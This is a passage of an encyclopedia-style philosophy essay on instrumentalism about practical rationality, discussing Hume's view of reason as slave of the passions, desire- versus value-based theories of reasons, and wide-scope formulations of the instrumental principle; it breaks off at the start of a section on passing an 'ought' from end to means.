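# Instrumentalism about Practical Rationality: Whether Reason Judges Only Means or Also Ends

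## What does instrumentalism about practical rationality claim?

Instrumentalism is a view about practical reason, which is reasoning about what to do. It holds that practical rationality requires only that people take effective means to the ends they have, and never that they have some ends rather than others. Philosophers usually trace the view to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher who called reason the slave of the passions, and contrast it with the view of Immanuel Kant, who held that reason also requires people to obey the moral law. Social scientists commonly assume that nobody can reason about final ends.

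In this debate, an end is anything a person aims at. A final end is one she wants for its own sake, not because it leads to something else.

### The unwritten thesis

Suppose a doctoral student intends to finish her thesis by June. She knows that she will finish in time only if she writes every day, starting now, but she does not write and does not intend to start. She remembers the deadline, and nobody is stopping her. She still intends to finish by June, and would sincerely say so if asked.

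Most philosophers would describe her failure as means-end incoherence. She intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary for it, but she does not intend that means. We can recognize this incoherence without having an opinion on whether theses are worth writing.

It matters that she *intends* to finish and does not merely wish to. Jonathan Way's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with someone who wants to work on a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing. She will fail to take the means to one of the things she wants, but she is not irrational for that, because there is nothing wrong with having conflicting desires. If she has decided to work on the paper and then does nothing about it, however, she is open to criticism. In an older tradition, whatever a person desires counts as an end, and she should satisfy her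 desires as fully as possible overall. Both uses of "end" survive, so it is worth checking which one an author means.

On almost any view, the student described so far is irrational. Instrumentalism limits what can be criticized in this way. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defines it as the doctrine that people's choice of means can be more or less rational but their ends cannot. Imagine a second student, who intends to copy out the telephone directory by hand before June and gets up at six every morning to do it. An instrumentalist may find this sad or baffling. But if she wants to copy the directory for its own sake, and doing so doesn't get in the way of anything she cares about more, the instrumentalist will count her as rational, unlike the first student.

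The condition about sacrificing other ends is part of the doctrine. Fehige allows reason to favour one end over another when the choice affects how fully people attain their ends. If finishing by June would wreck the first student's health, and she cares more about her health than about the date, an instrumentalist can tell her to give up the date for the sake of her own end of staying healthy. An instrumentalist can also criticise an end that she has only as a means. If she wants the doctorate solely to please her father, and he does not care about doctorates, she has picked a bad way of pleasing him. But an instrumentalist cannot criticise her final ends taken together.

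How permissive instrumentalism is depends on what counts as an end, as Fehige points out. On his account, roughly, a state of affairs is dear to a person if picturing it fully and vividly would please her. So if a student felt nothing on picturing her finished thesis this way, the thesis was not one of her final ends, even if she said it was. A demanding definition of an end can therefore exclude some supposed ends, which instrumentalism seems unable to do, without calling any end irrational.

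### Coherence and reasons

Calling the student irrational can be a claim about whether her attitudes and actions cohere with one another, or about what she has reason to do. Kolodny and Brunero draw this distinction at the start of *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She asks the second question when she deliberates, and a friend asks it when advising her. A reason in this sense, which philosophers call a *normative* reason, is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, not one that merely explains why someone acted. Other reasons can outweigh it, so a person can have a reason to do something that she ought not to do, all things considered.

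What a person has reason to do can differ from what it is rational for them to do. The best-known case comes from Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979). A man wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him holds gin, but it holds petrol. Williams thinks it natural to say that the man has no reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he has. Yet if he does drink it, he acts rationally relative to his false belief, because his action fits his desire and his belief, and his only mistake is about what is in the bottle.

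Nobody disputes the man's end in that case. Kolodny and Brunero's second case is harder, because correcting the agent's beliefs would change nothing. A madman wants to start a nuclear war more than anything else, and he intends to do so. He knows that he will start one if he intends to press a certain button, and that otherwise he will not. If he forms that intention, his attitudes are perfectly coherent. Whether he ought to form it depends on where reasons come from. A desire-based theory says that what people have reason to do ultimately depends on what they desire, so it implies that he ought to. A value-based theory says that reasons for final ends come from what is worth having or doing, whether or not anyone desires it. On that theory, presumably, it is not the case that he ought to.

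Desire-based theorists disagree about the petrol case. Some hold that reasons depend on what would in fact satisfy a person's strongest desires, so the man with the bottle has no reason to drink from it, while others hold that he has a reason because he believes drinking would satisfy his. Both views imply the same thing about the madman, since all his beliefs are true.

Confusing whether someone is coherent with what she has reason to do makes a bad argument look good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) reconstructs the argument from Stephen Darwall's book *Impartial Reason* (1983). Its premise is that it is irrational not to intend what one believes to be the means to one's end. The first inference is that whoever fails to intend the means is failing to respond to a reason, and the second is that people's reasons therefore depend on their ends. Suppose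 that Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that this requires using a cleaver, but does not intend to use one. She is incoherent, but the argument also implies that she has a strong reason to use the cleaver, just because she adopted a vile end. Darwall rejected the first inference, arguing that Jo violates a requirement of coherence but that nothing follows about what she has reason to do.

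Darwall's move is now common, and it has left the word "rational" with two uses. Some philosophers, including John Broome and T. M. Scanlon, reserve it for coherence. Others also call it irrational to bet one's life savings on a horse race, even if the gambler's attitudes are coherent, because the reasons against doing so are so strong. A philosopher who reserves the word for coherence can say that the madman is not irrational and still believe that he has overwhelming reason not to press the button.

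### Three views that go by Hume's name

Three separate claims travel under the label "Humean", and arguments for one of them often get spent on another.

Way defines instrumentalism as the claim that the principles of instrumental rationality are the only principles of practical rationality. The desire-based theory is a claim about the source of reasons. As Finlay and Schroeder put it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008), if there is a reason for someone to do something, she must have some desire that her doing it would serve, and that desire is the source of the reason. The third claim, the Humean theory of motivation, is that beliefs alone never move anyone to act and that a desire must also be present. This is a psychological claim, and by itself it implies nothing about what is rational.

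An instrumentalist can reject the desire-based theory of reasons and hold that rationality consists in fitting means to ends, while reasons come from what is worth doing. Tilley (1988), in *'Humean' Rationality, Morality, and Reasons for Action*, defends the instrumental view against the charge that it makes individual desires the source of all reasons. He also denies that it presupposes a desire among the causes of every action. If he is right, instrumentalism does not depend on the Humean theory of motivation either.

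The desire-based theory can likewise be held without instrumentalism. Way observes that a desire-based theorist may hold that wanting to do something for its own sake gives a person a reason to do it. Someone who wants to dance then has a reason to dance, even if dancing is not a means to anything. This theorist accepts a principle about reasons for final ends as well as one about means. The desire-based theory does not require the Humean theory of motivation either. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, trace one recent defence of the desire-based theory to Mark Schroeder. That defence starts from the fact that some people like dancing and others detest it, which seems to make a difference to what they have reason to do, rather than from a theory of what moves people.

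Michael Smith is the usual example of someone who accepts the Humean theory of motivation without a Humean account of reasons. He has defended the theory, but he calls his account of reasons "anti-Humean". He expects that all agents, given full information and time to resolve the conflicts among their desires, would end up with the same desires. If he is right, what people have reason to do does not vary with what they happen to want now.

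Inferring the claim about reasons from the claim about motivation requires the further premise that nothing is a reason for a person unless it could motivate her. That premise is at least as controversial as the conclusion. The labels do not help readers notice this gap. For instance, *Humean Instrumentalism and the Motivational Capacity of Reason* (Yarnell 2002) uses "Humean instrumentalism" for the desire-based theory, the view that all reasons rest on antecedent desires.

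### What "the only kind" could mean

People often state instrumentalism as the thesis that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality. Kolodny and Brunero identify four things this could mean.

Instrumentalism could be a thesis about incoherence, that the only way to be practically incoherent is to be means-end incoherent. Taken literally, this looks false. It seems incoherent to believe that one ought to do something and not intend to do it, or to intend two things while believing that doing one rules out the other. An instrumentalist can perhaps account for the second case, since a person with two such intentions is certain to miss one of her ends. The first is harder to describe as means-end incoherence. Way thinks it more plausible that practical rationality consists in having attitudes and actions that fit together, and that the instrumental principle is one of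 several rules for how they should fit. Many philosophers hold some version of this view. It keeps the instrumentalist's central thought, that no final end is irrational taken singly, but it does not guarantee the conclusions people expect from it. Smith, who accepts such a view, argues that it makes moral conduct rational after all.

On a second reading, instrumentalism claims that the only truth about practical reasons is that they transmit from ends to means. For example, if there is reason to cure the patient, there is reason to fetch the drug. But if this were the only truth about practical reasons, there would be no reason to pursue any end, and so none to transmit to the means. An instrumentalist cannot mean this unless she is willing to deny that there are any practical reasons.

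Third, the thesis could be about the form reasons take. On this reading, every reason for an action is that the action will help bring about some desired or valuable state of affairs. Desire-based theorists must accept this, but some value-based theorists accept it too, so accepting it does not commit someone to the view that reason does not judge ends. It does conflict with the view that an action can be worth doing because it honours or respects something, whether or not it brings anything about.

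On the last reading, all deliberation is about means. A person can ask what she wants most, but there is no serious further question about what is worth wanting. This comes closest to the popular picture of instrumentalism, and a desire-based theorist is committed to most of it. But Kolodny and Brunero warn against taking it to mean that nobody can criticise anyone's ends. If a man's strongest present desire is for his health, but out of habit he forms the intention to smoke, a desire-based theorist can tell him that he ought not to aim at smoking at all, however effective his means.

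In the strict sense, then, "instrumentalism" refers to the first reading, refined as needed to avoid the obvious counterexamples. The third and fourth readings are mostly ways of stating the desire-based theory or its consequences.

### Hypothetical and categorical imperatives

Philosophers usually describe the dispute in Kant's terms. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he divided imperatives, or commands of reason, into two kinds. A hypothetical imperative binds a person because of an end she has. For example, "If you intend to go to law school, take the admissions test" doesn't bind anyone who has no end that the test would serve. For Kant, having an end means willing it, which is closer to intending than to desiring. A categorical imperative binds a person whatever her ends are. "If someone is drowning nearby, help" is meant to be an example.

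The second definition says both that the command applies to people regardless of their ends and that they have a reason to obey it regardless of their ends. The philosopher Philippa Foot pointed out that the first can be true without the second. A rule of etiquette or a club rule may apply to someone who cares nothing for it, even if he has no reason to follow it. So the fact that people apply moral rules to the unwilling is not enough to show that morality is categorical in Kant's full sense.

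In Kant's terms, an instrumentalist thinks that reason contains no categorical demand to pursue any particular end. The view faces an internal difficulty, however, because the instrumental principle seems to bind everybody, whatever they want, and so may itself be a categorical demand.

### What is at stake

If instrumentalism is true, a person who has cruel ends or is bent on his own ruin need not be irrational. Acting morally is rational only when it is a good means to one's ends, and it seems easy to imagine cases where it is not. The instrumentalist can still call a cruel person cruel and lock him up, but she cannot say that he has made a mistake in reasoning that he would correct if he thought more clearly.

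The desire-based theory goes further, because it implies that the madman has reason to press the button unless doing so would frustrate something else he wants. An instrumentalist with a value-based theory of reasons can say that he is coherent but has no good reason to start his war.

Many people accept the view in spite of this. As Wallace and Kiesewetter explain, the instrumental principle has struck many philosophers as the one unproblematic requirement of practical reason, because it does not seem to presuppose objective values by which to judge what people pursue. Such values are hard to fit into the world that the sciences describe. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special about Humeanism*, observes that opponents of the Humean position usually grant that the considerations it recognises are reasons, and argue only that there are others. They have mostly accepted that the burden of proof is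 theirs, though Hubin asks whether this is warranted.

Instrumentalism's rivals disagree about what it leaves out. Value-based theorists such as Joseph Raz say that practical reason is the capacity to recognise and respond to what is worth doing. Others, including Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins, start from the vagueness of most people's ends. Someone who wants to be a loyal friend or to succeed in her career must first work out what that would consist of, and in doing so she is already reasoning about ends. Defenders of prudence hold that a rational person must look after her own good, future as well as present. Kantians hold that reason requires everyone to choose within the limits of the moral law. A more sceptical position than instrumentalism rejects every norm of practical reason, including the instrumental one, and several scholars now think that Hume held it.

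## Did Hume think reason only serves given ends?

Philosophers who call Hume an instrumentalist usually have in mind a few pages of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section *Of the influencing motives of the will*, he wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By a passion he meant any desire, aversion or emotion, including ones that people barely feel. Soon afterwards he added that a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched does not go against reason.

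These remarks sound like instrumentalism, and many readers have taken them that way. But some scholars think Hume gave practical reason a smaller role than instrumentalists do, and others think he gave it a larger one.

### Hume's target

Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, advises reading these pages as a reply to two earlier British philosophers. Samuel Clarke held that reason perceives unchanging facts about which conduct is fitting, and that these facts oblige people to act accordingly. On his view, denying them offends against reason as much as asserting a contradiction does. William Wollaston held that actions make statements, and that an immoral action is one that states something false.

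Against such views, Hume set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion. He thought reason either compares ideas, as in mathematics, or infers from experience what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt, and the arithmetic would not move him if he wanted nothing. Likewise, learning that a cause and its effect are connected will not make a person act if she is indifferent to both. When she wants something, reasoning shows her what would bring it about, and she comes to desire the means too.

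Hume then argued that only an impulse can hold back an impulse. Reason supplies none of its own, so it cannot resist a passion, which is why he called it a slave. This argument is about what moves people. It comes close to the Humean theory of motivation and does not yet show which actions or preferences are rational.

### The argument from representation

Hume admitted that his opinion might seem extraordinary, and he offered a further argument to confirm it. In steps, it runs roughly as follows.

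1. Something can be contrary to truth and reason only by misrepresenting, that is, by being a copy that fails to match its original.
2. A passion is not a copy of anything. A man who is angry is simply in a certain state, as he is when he is thirsty or more than five feet tall.
3. So a passion cannot misrepresent anything.
4. So a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

Hume returned to the argument in the third book of the *Treatise*. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he defined reason as the discovery of truth or falsehood, extended his earlier conclusion to choices and actions, and added that none of these can *conform* to reason either. Actions, he wrote, "may be laudable or blameable; but they cannot be reasonable or unreasonable".

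The comparison with height is hard to accept. People are angry at someone or about something, and a desire can be for fruit, but being five feet tall isn't about anything. A defender of Hume can use a weaker premise, based on an idea that Mason finds in Michael Smith's work. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. If someone wants it to be sunny and it rains, her desire is not false. On this version, passions have objects but still do not represent how things are, and the conclusion still follows.

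The argument is weaker in its first premise, which rests on the assumption that misrepresenting the world is the only way to go against reason. John Broome, whom Mason quotes, thinks this assumption is the flaw in Hume's argument. An intention to finish a thesis is neither true nor false, but it may still clash with a person's other attitudes. Dorsey (2008), in *Hume's Internalism Reconsidered*, quotes David Phillips's similar point that if passions cannot be true or false, it doesn't follow that they cannot be correct or incorrect in some other way.

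### Two ways to be unreasonable

Hume allowed people to call a passion unreasonable in two cases. One is when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man fears a burglar who isn't there. The other is when the person acting on the passion chooses means that will not achieve his end, because he is wrong about causes and effects. Hume illustrated both mistakes with someone who sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly imagines that it is delicious, and then goes the wrong way about getting it. According to Hume, no third error can enter into our reasoning about actions.

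Even in these cases, Hume said, only the judgment is strictly unreasonable, not the passion. The belief that the fruit is delicious represents the fruit, so it can be false. The desire for the fruit depends on that belief but represents nothing, so it cannot be false, though Hume thought it would disappear once the man learned the truth. Calling the desire or the action unreasonable is, in Hume's words, a "figurative and improper way" of speaking. He also thought such mistakes were innocent, and that a man who makes them deserves pity more than blame.

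Hume's remark about the scratched finger is the first of three in this discussion. He also said that it is not contrary to reason to choose one's own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good. The example of the stranger shows that Hume was not recommending selfishness, since he considered extreme generosity no more contrary to reason than extreme selfishness. He was not calling any of these preferences rational either, because he held that if a passion involves no false belief and no ineffective means, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it". Instrumentalists tend to say that a person with bizarre final ends may be perfectly rational, which is a judgment in her favour that Hume did not make.

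### The lesser good

The remark about the lesser good conflicts with prudence. Suppose someone trades ten healthy years for the pleasure of smoking, understanding the consequences and agreeing that the years would be better for him. Defenders of prudence say that he is irrational, but Hume thought such a choice was not contrary to reason. He observed that a trivial good may arouse a stronger desire than a great one, much as a one-pound weight in the right position can lift a hundred pounds.

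The remark also conflicts with the desire-based theory of reasons, though less obviously, since the smoker wants the lesser good more ardently. Most desire-based theorists think that what a person ought to do depends on what would best satisfy her desires as a whole, not on her most ardent desire of the moment. Dorsey gives the example of someone who wants a candy bar but whose other desires, taken together, outweigh her desire to eat it. Suppose that the candy bar is within reach, so that her craving is for the moment stronger than any of her other desires, and she eats it knowing all this. If her "lesser good" is the option that serves her desires less well overall, the desire-based theory implies that she had most reason to refrain, but Hume would say that her preference was not contrary to reason.

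Hume may instead have meant that a person's good is her pleasure, which would fit his talk of "enjoyment" in the same passage. Someone can care about other things more than pleasure, and the desire-based theory might then approve of her choice. This still goes beyond Hume, because the theory holds that her desire gives her a reason, and he said only that the understanding has no objection. A desire-based theorist may reply that reasons come from desire and not from the understanding. That may be true, but Hume did not claim it in this passage.

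### Hume as an instrumentalist

Evidence for the instrumentalist reading is easy to find. Hume held that reason's job is to serve the passions, which it does by discovering means. One of the two ways he thought a passion could be unreasonable is by resting on a mistake about means. His later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) seems to support the same reading. Hume's example there is a man who says that he exercises to stay healthy, and that he wants health because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, the man can give no reason, because Hume considered avoiding pain an ultimate end.

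Dorsey denies that this last passage is about what people have reason to do. He thinks Hume is asking for an explanation of the man's behaviour and that the passage supports only the Humean theory of motivation. He adds that Hume traced what is desirable to "human sentiment and affection" in general, which may differ from what a particular person wants. An instrumentalist might answer that every step of Hume's example appeals to what this one man wants.

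Mason discusses Elizabeth Radcliffe's 1997 defence of the instrumentalist reading, which relies on a different sort of example. A woman feels displeasure at cruelty and so comes to believe that she ought not to be cruel. She works out that she can avoid cruelty here only by not talking about her success in front of a less fortunate friend, and concludes that she ought not to talk about it. She starts from a feeling and uses reason to find the means, and Radcliffe sees no good ground for denying that this is practical reasoning.

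But suppose the woman reaches her conclusion and boasts anyway. On Radcliffe's reading, Hume would call her less than virtuous but not irrational. So Radcliffe's Hume accepts that people reason about means, but he does not hold the view, essential to strict instrumentalism, that reason *requires* anyone to take them.

### Hume as a sceptic

The sceptical reading starts from this missing requirement. Jean Hampton (1995), Elijah Millgram (1995) and Christine Korsgaard (1997) argued that Hume recognised no practical reason at all, not even reason about means. They can point to Hume's statements that reason is "perfectly inert" and that actions cannot be reasonable or unreasonable. Both errors he allowed are errors of belief, and he said that even these make an action unreasonable only in an improper sense.

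As Mason reports, Korsgaard noticed that Hume never discusses people who fail to take the means to their ends without having made a mistake. She thinks he could not have recognised such people. On her reading, Hume took a person's end to be what she wants most, and what she wants most to be whatever she actually pursues. If a student says she wants to finish her thesis but watches television, then she wanted most to watch television. On this view, nobody could violate the instrumental principle, so it could not guide anyone. Korsgaard uses the point against instrumentalists generally, but it also works as a reading of Hume.

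Kieran Setiya objected in 2004, in a passage Dorsey quotes, that Hume used "reason" in these passages to mean the mental capacity by which people draw inferences and find out what is true. On this reading, when Hume said that passions cannot be contrary to reason, he meant that this capacity cannot find them false. He was not discussing normative reasons, so he did not deny that there are any. Dorsey therefore accepts that Hume was sceptical about the practical power of the faculty of reason, but denies that this makes him sceptical about reasons for action.

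Setiya's objection shows that the sceptics' conclusion does not follow from the famous passages, but it does not supply the norm about means and ends that they failed to find. Anyone who thinks Hume had standards for practical thought must look for them elsewhere in his work.

### Virtue and the calm passions

Hume distinguished between calm and violent passions. Violent passions, such as sudden fear or resentment at an injury, cause a disturbance that people can feel. Calm passions cause little or none, and people know them mostly by their effects. They include benevolence, the love of life, kindness to children and a general desire for what is good. Hume thought people mistake calm passions for reason because reasoning is also quiet. When a man controls his temper for the sake of his long-term plans, we say that his reason has defeated his passion, but on Hume's account a calm passion has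 defeated a violent one. Hume called this strength of mind and counted it as a virtue.

On the virtue reading, Hume's standards for practical thought are standards of character. Mason, who favours this approach, says that practical thinking can go wrong by being imprudent or unjust, and that being bad at fitting means to ends is one defect among several. The standards come from what Hume called the general point of view, in which people set aside their own interests and attachments and approve of traits that are useful or agreeable to their possessor or to others. Hume can then criticise the man who prefers the destruction of the world, although not for any failure of reason.

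Korsgaard objected that "virtue" would then play the role for Hume that "reason" plays for his opponents, making the disagreement merely verbal. Mason replies, rightly it seems, that the disagreement would still be substantive. Clarke thought that moral truths bind every rational being, whatever it feels. Hume's standards depend on feeling, and they have authority over human beings because of the kind of creatures we are. Clarke's moral truths would therefore bind a rational being without human sympathy, but Hume's standards would not.

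Dorsey goes further and argues that Hume believed in reasons that do not depend on the agent's desires. His evidence includes the *Enquiry*'s "sensible knave", who is generally honest but cheats whenever he can profit from it safely. Hume conceded that it would be difficult to find an argument that would convince the knave. Yet he also called knaves "the greatest dupes", because they give up the enjoyment of a good character for "worthless toys and gewgaws". Dorsey compares this with Hume's essay on taste, in which a bad critic's feelings about poems lose their authority because he lacks practice or is prejudiced. On Dorsey's reading, the knave has bad taste in ways of living, and he has a reason to be just even if nothing in him moves him to be.

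Hume was clearly criticising the knave's preferences, which counts against the view that he put final ends beyond all criticism. It is harder to establish that he also thought the knave has a *reason* to change. Dorsey relies on Hume's remark that moral inquiry aims to teach people their duty and to engage them to do it. But Hume could have wanted to engage people's feelings without supposing that people who remain unmoved are ignoring a reason. As Foot pointed out about etiquette, a standard can apply to someone without giving him a reason to comply.

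### "Ought only to be"

Hume wrote that reason is, and *ought* only to be, the slave of the passions. The "ought" is puzzling, because if reason cannot do anything else, there seems to be no point in saying that it should not.

An instrumentalist can take the phrase as a remark about reason's proper job. On this reading, reason is good at finding means but cannot choose final ends, and philosophers should not expect it to. This makes sense of the sentence, but it turns the "ought" into advice to philosophers about what to expect from reason, rather than a rule for people deciding what to do.

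On the sceptical reading, there are no demands of practical reason, so Hume's "ought" cannot express one. A sceptic may treat the phrase as rhetoric against moralists who say that reason ought to rule. She may also read it as denying that anyone is obliged to make reason the master, since nobody could do so.

The virtue reading can take "ought" more literally. Mason notes that Hume counted judgments of virtue, vice and duty as "ought" judgments, and Hume traced these to feelings of approval and disapproval. "Reason ought to serve the passions" could then mean that people, from the general point of view, approve of characters in whom reason serves the passions. But they surely approve only if the passions are decent, and Hume's sentence mentions passions in general. He did not introduce the calm passions until several paragraphs later. None of the three interpretations fits perfectly, and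 it would be unwise to rest a theory of Hume on one phrase.

### The burning hotel and the turned signpost

The following case helps to show how far Hume's account is from a modern account of means-end rationality. A guest wakes up to find her hotel on fire. She intends to get out alive. She knows that the fire has blocked the stairs and that she will escape only if she climbs out of the window onto a low roof, which she could easily do. But she neither climbs out nor intends to. All her beliefs are true, so she makes neither of the two errors Hume describes, yet she seems clearly irrational.

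Hume could reply that a stronger passion, such as a fear of heights, must be holding her back. Then she is doing what she most wants, and she has made no mistake. This explains her behaviour but leaves out that she still intends to escape. He could also say that panic has overcome her calm love of life, so she lacks strength of mind. That is at least a criticism, and it is the best Hume can offer. But it wouldn't apply to a guest who sits quietly on the bed without panic, still intending to leave but doing nothing about it, and Hume seems to have assumed that no such people exist.

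A traveller who wants to reach Edinburgh by evening takes the wrong road because somebody has turned the signpost round. He has chosen an ineffective means because of a false belief, which is the second error Hume describes. But he is coherent, like Williams's man with the bottle of petrol, and most philosophers today would call him unlucky and perfectly rational. Hume would also have excused him, but the example shows that Hume's test detects false beliefs rather than bad thinking. If the traveller had chosen the right road by tossing a coin and trusting the result, his belief would have been true and his means effective, so his desire to take that road would have passed the test.

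### How Humean was Hume?

Of the three claims called Humean, the theory of motivation is the one Hume most clearly held. He argued at length that reason alone does not move anyone to act, and even readers who disagree about the rest, such as Radcliffe and Dorsey, accept that he held something like this. It is much more doubtful that he held the desire-based theory of reasons. In the famous passages he did not say that wanting something gives a person a reason to pursue it, and his remark about the lesser good fits badly with the usual versions of the theory.

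Strict instrumentalism is also hard to find in the *Treatise*. A chapter in *Hume on motivation and virtue* (2009) says that for Hume the only genuine practical reason is theoretical reason in the service of desire, as when people calculate means to their ends. The text seems to support no more than that. *What's Special about Humeanism* describes modern Humean theories as descendants of Hume's own that continue his attack on those who treat the faculty of reason as a source of reasons for acting. Hume certainly makes that attack, but to call the hotel guest irrational, an instrumentalist also needs a norm connecting what people intend with the means they believe necessary, and Hume doesn't provide one.

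## What exactly must a rational agent do about the means to its ends?

Most philosophers agree that the hotel guest, who intends to escape but not to use the window, violates some norm. They disagree about how to state the norm, and so about whether she ought to climb out and whether she could comply with it by deciding to stay.

### Which ends and which means

The norm applies to the ends a person intends, including those she doesn't think good, but not to everything she wants. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, imagines people who decide, against their better judgment, to buy a bottle of rum at midnight, and who track down the one shop in town that will sell it to them. They are good at pursuing an end they don't endorse. If they had made the same decision and then ignored the only open shop, they would have been irrational in the same way as the hotel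 guest.

The requirement to take the means depends on the agent's commitment to the end. Wallace thinks this commitment distinguishes intending from wanting. A person can want global warming to stop immediately while believing that it can't, but she cannot intend to do what she believes impossible.

The norm also applies only to means that the person believes necessary. Way's encyclopedia entry notes that even if flying is the best way to get from London to Paris, it could be rational to take a slower route and visit friends on the way.

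Even a requirement to intend whatever is necessary for one's ends is slightly too broad. Kolodny and Brunero discuss a dentist who believes she cannot remove a tooth without causing pain. She need not intend the pain, because she can expect to remove the tooth whether or not she intends to hurt anyone. But she must intend to use her instruments. The requirement also depends on timing. A new doctoral student may know she will have to submit final paperwork to get her degree, but she need not intend to submit it yet if she trusts herself to do so when the time comes.

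Strictly, then, a person is means-end incoherent only if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Joseph Raz observed that opportunities for such incoherence may be very rare. The student with the June deadline has one, because she believes that she must start writing now.

Some philosophers find this focus too narrow and would include desires, as well as means that merely help. Decision theory handles many such cases with probabilities. But the narrow case is where people most agree that something has gone wrong, so it is a good test of any proposed wording.

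### The simple principle

The most natural wording is this:

> *Simple principle:* If you intend E and believe M necessary for it, you ought to do M.

The simple principle implies, plausibly, that the thesis writer ought to write. But suppose another student intends to pass an exam and believes he can do so only by cheating. The principle then implies that he ought to cheat, and that he made this true just by forming an intention. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Jo's supposed reason to use the cleaver, which Darwall rejected, is another example.

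A defender might claim instead that intending an end gives a person *a* reason to take the means, which other reasons can outweigh. In *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, Way argues that this is too weak. He describes someone at a fair who intends to ride the rollercoaster and believes that she must stand in line for it, but doesn't intend to do so. Even if she has some reason to stand in line, that would not explain why she is irrational, since there is generally nothing wrong with failing to do what one has only some reason to do.

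The retreat also allows a milder form of bootstrapping, because Jo would still have given herself a reason to use the cleaver. John Broome has pointed out that the parallel claim about beliefs would be odd. If believing something gave a person a reason to believe whatever follows from it, then believing anything would give a person a reason to believe it, because every proposition follows from itself.

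### Forbidding the combination

Thomas Hill, Stephen Darwall, Broome and Wallace have all defended some version of a different principle:

> *Wide-scope principle:* You ought [to intend M, if you intend E and believe M necessary for it].

The name refers to the scope of the word "ought", which here governs everything inside the brackets. In the simple principle it governs only the means, so philosophers call that principle *narrow-scope*. The wide-scope principle in effect forbids the combination of attitudes that makes someone means-end incoherent. A person can comply by intending the means, by giving up the end, or by giving up the belief that connects them. So it doesn't follow that the exam candidate ought to cheat, because he could comply by giving up his intention to pass.

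Beliefs work in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality discusses Ali, who believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but also that he cannot fly. Ali's beliefs are inconsistent, so he should change at least one of them. It would be absurd to conclude that he ought to believe he can fly, since he could instead stop believing that he is Superman.

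The wide-scope principle also lets us criticise the rum buyers if they ignore the only open shop, without claiming that they have any reason to buy rum.

Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny object that the principle treats all ways of complying alike. Suppose the thesis writer doesn't feel like writing, so she persuades herself that she can do it all in the last week of May. She has escaped the incoherence by giving up her belief, but this seems much less rational than starting to write. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* adds that giving up an end may seem more like escaping a requirement than complying with it.

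Defenders of the wide-scope principle reply that it governs only which attitudes may go together, while separate rules, including one against wishful thinking, govern what people may base their attitudes on. This seems a good answer to the case of the convenient belief, because the student's new belief would be just as badly founded if she had no thesis to write. Her mistake is therefore not a failure to fit means to ends. The answer is less complete for someone who drops an end merely because she hasn't taken the means. Wide-scopers have to say that she is now coherent, and that anything wrong with how she became coherent is a different fault.

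### Ends that cannot be given up

Kieran Setiya, drawing on earlier work by Patricia Greenspan, raised another problem, which Schroeder has also pressed. Suppose a man intends to smoke and psychologically cannot give up this intention. He knows he must buy cigarettes to smoke, and he can't give up that belief either. The argument runs as follows.

1. He ought to avoid intending to smoke while not intending to buy cigarettes.
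2. The only way he can avoid this is by intending to buy cigarettes.
3. If someone ought to do something, he ought to do whatever is necessary for it.
4. So he ought to intend to buy cigarettes.

The conclusion may be false, since perhaps he ought not to smoke at all. If so, the wide-scope principle allows bootstrapping after all, at least for people who cannot give up their ends.

Raz has a related argument that doesn't require anyone to be stuck. He holds that a reason to do something is also a reason to do anything that would achieve it. One way to avoid intending to kill the president without intending to hire an assassin is to intend to hire one. So if killing the president requires an assassin, everyone has some reason to intend to hire one, including people who wish the president well. Rippon (2011) rejects Raz's principle about reasons. In Broome's counterexample, a person has a reason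 to relieve her hunger and could do so by eating a sandwich or by killing herself, but it's hard to accept that she has any reason to kill herself.

This doesn't answer Setiya, whose argument relies only on necessary means. Way concedes that the standard wide-scope principle fails as a claim about what people ought to do. But he thinks its central idea survives if we distinguish two kinds of reason for or against an intention. Suppose a billionaire offers a large prize to anyone who intends to drink an unpleasant toxin. The prize is a *state-given* reason for the intention, because it is a benefit of having the intention. The fact that the toxin would make the drinker ill is an *object-given* reason against the intention, because it concerns the drinking itself.

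Way argues that object-given reasons for one attitude don't pass to other attitudes that happen to be necessary for having it. His example is Harry, who has good reason to give money to charity but can't bring himself to intend it unless he also intends to tell all his colleagues. The chance to give comes before the chance to tell, so he could give without telling anyone, and telling his colleagues would only irritate them. Harry therefore has an object-given reason to intend to give but none to intend to tell.

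Way thinks the smoker is like Harry. The reason against the smoker's incoherent combination of attitudes is simply that buying cigarettes is necessary for smoking. Because this fact is about buying and smoking, not the benefits of any intention, it is an object-given reason and doesn't pass to the intention to buy.

One might doubt that this fact can be an object-given reason. Such reasons for an intention usually come from reasons for the intended action, and if smoking is impossible without buying cigarettes, there may be no reason to [buy them if one smokes], because nobody could do otherwise. Way replies with the example of a show that starts in an hour, a thousand miles away. Nobody could get there in time, so there may be no reason not to see it. But the fact that one cannot see it is surely a reason not to intend to see it.

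The example is persuasive, but Way weakens the principle to accommodate it. If an evil demon will kill you unless you are means-end incoherent, Way is inclined to say that you ought to be incoherent, although the object-given reasons still count against it. Broome retreats differently, presenting the principle as a claim about what rationality requires and leaving open whether there is always a reason to comply.

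### Passing an "ought" from end to means

Christine Korsgaard and Raz, among others, avoid bootstrapping by starting from ends that a person ought to have, rather than ends she intends:

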